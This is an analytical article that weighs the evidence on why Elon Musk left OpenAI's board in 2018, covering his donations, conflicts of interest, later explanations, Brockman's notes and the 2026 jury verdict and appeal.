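Zilis gave the jury a gentler explanation of her question, saying she wanted to know whether, "in his heart of hearts", Musk wished to continue with OpenAI. She called the period a "weird halfway breakup" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Her account is believable, because Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent and the founders were still meeting. The other founders also knew that she worked for him and used her to reach him. But she asked specifically about keeping information flowing, and he told her to stay close in the same message that announced his plan to take OpenAI's people. He still had access to news from inside OpenAI after he resigned as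 a director.

Tesla and OpenAI still competed for researchers after Musk resigned. Leaving the board made this easier for Musk, who could now recruit OpenAI's staff without breaching a director's duty to OpenAI. OpenAI benefited because someone planning to hire its researchers no longer had a vote on its budget, pay and strategy.

The word "potential" fits the rivalry over AGI better. Zilis testified that Musk's Tesla AGI laboratory was "an idea on paper" and that "he didn't build it". She said Tesla's AI teams worked on Autopilot and the chips it needed, while OpenAI did fundamental research. Her closeness to Musk is a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but it is supported by the fact that he eventually built his AGI laboratory at xAI.

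Even so, Musk was taking the idea seriously while he was a director. He wrote to Zilis that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a successful force" if he focused on Tesla's AI. Luciano-Adams places this message on the day he resigned, while the Financial Times associates it with late 2017. If the earlier date is right, Musk stayed on the board for weeks or months while considering a competitor that he thought would leave OpenAI little chance of success.

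The Tesla proposal was itself a conflict of interest, because Musk was urging a charity he co-chaired to attach itself to a company he ran and partly owned. Boards usually handle such a conflict by having the interested director disclose it and leave the decision to the others. The other founders refused the deal in February 2018, but Musk could not have stepped aside from every decision about research and hiring.

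OpenAI therefore understated the conflict by calling it "potential" and "future". The conflict over staff had been real since at least June 2017, and the one over the Tesla proposal was real by the end of that autumn. Only the competing AGI laboratory was still hypothetical. But Musk had stayed on the board for at least eight months after the conflict began, so the conflict alone cannot explain why he left in February.

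### What Musk paid

The court order on FindLaw contains the best figures for Musk's donations. The judge treated them as undisputed.

| Payment | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly grants | 2016 to 2017 | $5 million a quarter |
| Office rent, in total | September 2016 to September 2020 | $12.7 million |
| Office rent after the resignation | February 2018 to September 2020 | just under $10 million |
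| All donations | 2016 to 2020 | about $38 million |

Musk's quarterly grants of $5 million cannot have continued through both years, because eight of them would total $40 million, more than the $38 million he gave in all. Subtracting the rent from that $38 million leaves about $25 million, or five grants. If the first came in the spring of 2016, the fifth came in the spring of 2017.

That fits the messages the jury saw. In August 2017 Zilis told Teller that OpenAI was "likely to realize this week" that Musk had put the $5 million payment on hold, and she expected a "big psychological impact", according to Briefs. Musk told the other founders on September 20 that he would no longer fund OpenAI without a firm commitment from them, but he had already been withholding the money for several weeks. The newsletter is a weak source for the exact date, though the arithmetic also points to a halt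 around mid-year.

Musk stopped paying while the founders were negotiating how much of the new company he would own and control, which gave him leverage whether or not he intended it. At the full rate, his grants were worth $20 million a year, about 60 percent of OpenAI's 2017 revenue. By OpenAI's account, Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations", but OpenAI did not give the amount. In February 2018 it announced a larger contribution from Hoffman, who had already helped replace Musk's money.

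### Whether he stopped funding OpenAI

Musk's grants to OpenAI stopped about half a year before he left, and his rent payments continued for two and a half years afterwards. His last payment came on September 14, 2020. Semafor, however, reported that his payments stopped after his departure and that this left OpenAI unable to afford to train its models.

Musk stopped funding OpenAI's research but still paid its rent. OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay for an office itself. About a quarter of everything he gave OpenAI arrived after he left the board. That money averaged just under $4 million a year, about a fifth of the yearly rate of his earlier grants, and OpenAI could not spend it on researchers or computers.

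Brockman had worried about the office when he considered breaking with Musk. In November 2017 he wrote in his private notes that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that he was "just thinking about the office". He may have feared that Musk would stop paying for it. But Musk kept paying for the office for eighteen months after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019.

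Musk donated to OpenAI through intermediaries. The first was YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may recommend which charity should receive it.

OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore made no cash donations to it and could not sue over them. The judge refused to end the case on that ground, noting that neither side had identified an occasion when an intermediary failed to pass on his money. The phrase "Musk's donations" is a fair description of where the money came from.

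Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who testified as OpenAI's expert, traced Musk's donations and said OpenAI spent all of them as he had intended, on the nonprofit's mission, Local News Matters reported.

### The other totals in circulation

Musk accepted the court's figure under oath. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he testified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Three other figures have circulated:

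- **$45 million.** In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had raised "less than $45M" from Musk. This is an upper limit, so it is consistent with $38 million.
- **$44 million.** Musk's complaint in the state lawsuit of February 2024 put his contributions at more than $44 million. That is about $6 million above the figure he later gave on the stand, and the lower number is the better one to use.
- **$100 million.** Musk wrote on X in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, and Semafor used the same figure later that month. It is more than two and a half times what he testified to.

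OpenAI's tax filings list about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. If Musk gave $38 million, other donors gave about $95 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it raised more than $90 million from them. If he gave $44 million, the others gave about $89 million, slightly less than OpenAI stated. If he gave $100 million, they gave only about $33 million.

OpenAI's donors collectively pledged the $1 billion it announced at its launch in 2015. Musk had suggested the number and told the others, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Taken literally, that promise would have cost him around $900 million. When Savitt pressed him about the shortfall at the trial, Musk said that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017, that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

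## Musk's later explanations and the evidence

### The posts of February 2019

Musk gave his own account of his departure on Twitter on February 17, 2019, almost a year after OpenAI announced it. Three days earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-2, a program that could turn a sentence or two into a plausible fake news story, and had withheld the most capable versions. When a follower brought up the program, Musk replied that he had "not been involved closely with OpenAI for over a year" and had no management or board oversight, so he was probably distancing himself from the controversy.

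He then gave three reasons for leaving. One was that he had to focus on "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at Tesla and SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019). The other two, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, were that "Tesla was competing for some of same people as OpenAI" and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". He wrote that, all in all, "it was just better to part ways on good terms".

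Musk did have a heavy workload, as Tesla was struggling to build enough Model 3s in early 2018. OpenAI also recalls Zilis saying in autumn 2017 that Musk might reopen the for-profit talks, but not for six to nine months, partly so that he could concentrate on the car. But he was still willing to take on more at OpenAI if he thought it could win. He had asked to be its chief executive in September 2017, and on January 31, 2018 he offered the other founders two possible futures, in one of which he would become much more involved.

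The competition for staff is the best documented of the three explanations, because Musk had hired Karpathy in 2017 and told Zilis in February 2018 that he would try to recruit three or four more people.

His third reason is the vaguest. OpenAI built GPT-2 after he left, though readers in 2019 could have taken this reason as a comment on that model. The emails of early 2018 show disagreements about money and management. Musk opposed the coin offering, and the others rejected his proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla. He mentioned neither dispute in 2019, so he did not have to explain to Tesla's shareholders that he had wanted their company to pay for OpenAI's research.

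### From "no financial interest" to "not what I intended"

OpenAI announced its for-profit arm on March 11, 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms on August 31, 2018 and a draft of the announcement on March 6, 2019, and Musk answered neither, according to the court order on FindLaw. When press reports appeared, Musk asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm", but he did not object to the new company in that message. The request was consistent with his February posts, and it protected him from suspicion that he stood to profit from a business his charitable gifts had helped to start.

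Musk's public criticism of OpenAI began to grow harsher in 2020. In February, according to Inverse, he wrote that his "confidence in Dario for safety is not high", referring to Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's research. In September, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he called the licence "the opposite of open" and said OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

These complaints were about what OpenAI had become and explain little about Musk's actions in 2018. His emails from the weeks before he resigned are about Google, money and the board. At the farewell meeting, the safety researchers challenged him over the risk of an AI race. He had also agreed in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open over time.

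He made the same complaint more forcefully on February 17, 2023, a month after Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. He wrote that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit, and that it was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023). In March he asked how a nonprofit he had funded "somehow became a $30B market cap for-profit".

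By then Musk had a commercial interest in the argument. Semafor reported that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had made him furious, and that in December he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, which OpenAI had under a contract from before he bought Twitter. OpenAI dates the start of xAI, his competing company, to March 2023.

The posts are partly fair, because Musk never proposed a company that depended on Microsoft. But he had wanted a for-profit. In a September 2017 call about creating one, he said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". OpenAI points out that it has roughly this structure today. The big difference is that Musk expected to control it.

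He sued over the grievance in February 2024, withdrew the case in June without explanation and filed a new one in August, according to Fortune (2025). His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but only two against OpenAI and its leaders went to trial. On the Friday before jury selection, the judge granted what Fortune (2026) describes as his request to "streamline" the case by dropping the fraud claims. To win on fraud, he would have had to prove that the other founders knowingly deceived him. On the two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, he could argue that they had misused his gifts regardless of what they had intended in 2017.

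### Whether he had stopped trusting the others

In April 2026, Musk testified that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017, which he had not mentioned in his 2019 posts. This was a convenient excuse for his missing donations, but his email ending the for-profit talks on September 20, 2017, supports it. He wrote that without a firm commitment from the others he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

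The others reassured Musk. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman told Zilis that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Brockman's private notes from around the same time are the strongest evidence on Musk's side.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that "this is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He would not say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and that converting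 to a B corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, in an entry headed "our plan", he remarked that "making the billions" would be nice.

In the longer extracts that OpenAI published in reply, the line about a lie comes just before a draft of what the two would tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". This context suggests that Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. The extracts also show that the founders disagreed about Musk. Altman said he would "prefer to have him involved" and did not want to "go to war". Sutskever had only "some pref for b-corp" and felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". The "we" who wanted Musk gone was mostly Brockman, perhaps joined at times by Sutskever.

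OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and his staff openly that they preferred a B corp. It also concedes that the two privately considered removing him from the board. Brockman's sentence about not being honest "in the end" is harder to explain, because in it he predicted how Musk would see events and agreed with that view. Musk had reason to doubt the reassurances he received.

The notes cannot show why Musk resigned. He did not see them until years later, so even if they justify his distrust, they don't prove that it drove him out. His behaviour at the time is mixed evidence. In the same entry, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had ended up providing 70 percent of the cash contributions, and predicting that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion that OpenAI needed. Musk told them that "one of the two of us is not based in reality". But by Brockman's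 account he was also "super supportive" of their attempt to raise the money, and said he would learn from them if they succeeded. He also kept paying OpenAI's rent long after it had announced its for-profit arm, though he could have stopped if he believed he was being deceived into funding a startup.

### The claim that he left over control

Semafor published the rival explanation in March 2023. Its sources said that in early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take control and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused. After a power struggle, Musk left and broke his promise of a very large donation.

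The Wall Street Journal, in an account carried by To Vima, also reported that Musk left after a power struggle. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI's for-profit arm, said that Musk "wanted to be CEO" and seemed to want OpenAI as "a private fiefdom". But Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla admitted he "wasn't privy" to the internal battles and told his interviewer to take the remark with a grain of salt.

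Brockman, who was in the room, testified that Musk wanted "unequivocal" control of the planned for-profit, at least at the start, while the others had proposed equal shares and perhaps more for Musk in return for cash (*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*). Musk's email of September 13, 2017 confirms that he demanded control. Altman's testimony that no one person should control AGI and Zilis's evidence on the terms Musk would accept also suggest this.

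As defendants, Altman and Brockman had an interest in showing that Musk sued because he failed to get control, which would make his claim to be defending a charity look weaker. Brockman also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, which he revealed at the trial, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Zilis was close to Musk, so her evidence carries more weight where it helps OpenAI.

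This evidence establishes why the for-profit talks collapsed in September 2017, but it explains Musk's resignation five months later less well, partly because of OpenAI's own account of those months. According to OpenAI, Musk congratulated the others in mid-January 2018 on a successful fundraising round, agreed to a coin offering that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. If that is accurate, he was content with OpenAI's direction four months after they had refused him control. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing this, since it makes Musk look less fixated on control than the rest of the post does.

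Brockman's November notes contain a similar hint. Musk offered to give donors "any fancy title" and to "diminish my own title" if that would help. But a title carries much less power than a vote, and only a month earlier he had asked for two more board seats.

OpenAI blames Musk's demand for control for the end of the for-profit talks, but it attributes his resignation to his pessimism about money. Retellings often conflate the two. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that Musk, as he left, put its "probability of success" at zero and announced plans for a rival AGI project at Tesla. In January 2026 it wrote that by February 2018 he had decided OpenAI could not raise enough money.

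Semafor's sources may also have conflated them. They placed the takeover proposal in early 2018, when the documents show Musk proposing to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and Semafor did not mention a merger. The simplest explanation is that the sources were describing the Tesla proposal. Musk would have run the laboratory as Tesla's chief executive, so the people who would have worked for him may well have seen the proposal as a takeover.

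### Which accounts fit together

Musk could have been overworked, competing with OpenAI for engineers, suspicious of the other founders and convinced that Google would win, all in the same month. Losing the fight over control would have made each of these matter more. A majority owner can replace colleagues he distrusts or change a strategy he doubts, but Musk had only one vote on a board he considered weak. OpenAI's 2018 explanation, his 2019 posts, his 2026 testimony and most of the rival account can therefore all be true, with each speaker giving the reasons that suited the occasion.

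OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year after Musk left, so that change cannot explain his departure, though his 2023 posts could suggest it does. He was also not insisting on a pure charity in February 2018, since his last proposal was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, a publicly listed company. Brockman wrote that he wanted Musk out, but nothing in the emails suggests that the others forced him to leave. On January 31, Musk himself raised the possibility of withdrawing.

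Musk's statements about Tesla are harder to reconcile. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla would build AGI, and in April he testified that Tesla is not pursuing it. The difference between current work and future plans could reconcile the two, but it is a weak explanation for statements made within weeks of each other. A promise of AGI appeals to Tesla's investors, but in court it would have supported OpenAI's argument that Musk left to build a rival at Tesla.

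Neither statement is good evidence of what Musk intended eight years earlier. His messages to Zilis and the questions OpenAI's staff asked at the farewell meeting are much better evidence, and they show that he was seriously considering an AGI laboratory at Tesla. Zilis testified that he never built it, which is compatible with his having considered it.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial did not settle any of this. On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI. It answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

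Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Because he filed his complaint in August 2024, the first claim was too late if the harm occurred before August 5, 2021, and the second if it occurred before August 5, 2022. A third claim, which accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, failed along with the first. The American Bazaar gives the cutoff for that claim as November 14, 2021.

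Musk argued that he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. His silence in 2018 and 2019 weakened this argument, because Altman had sent him the plans for the for-profit arm before it existed. His September 2020 post about Microsoft's capture of OpenAI also weakened it, because he wrote it eleven months before the first cut-off date. The judge had partly supported him in January, noting that nothing suggested Altman told him how high the cap on investors' profits was (above $250 billion), or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

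Musk told the jury that his trust began to fade around 2017. This explained the missing donations, but it weakened his argument on the time limit, which was that he could not have discovered the breach until 2023. The testimony is a little more believable because it hurt his case on that point.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing, which the jury had just decided, was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn a factual finding supported by substantial evidence. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University,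 also thought such a ruling could be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). It is unclear whether they have filed it. Part of the California case was still pending that summer because the judge had set Musk's antitrust claims aside for a later phase. On July 1 she appointed a mediator for those claims and any others without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

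*OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, a late November article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), still described the May trial as a defeat for Musk. His companies' separate antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas is due before a jury in March 2027. It concerns the market for chatbots, so the jurors will not need to decide why he left OpenAI.
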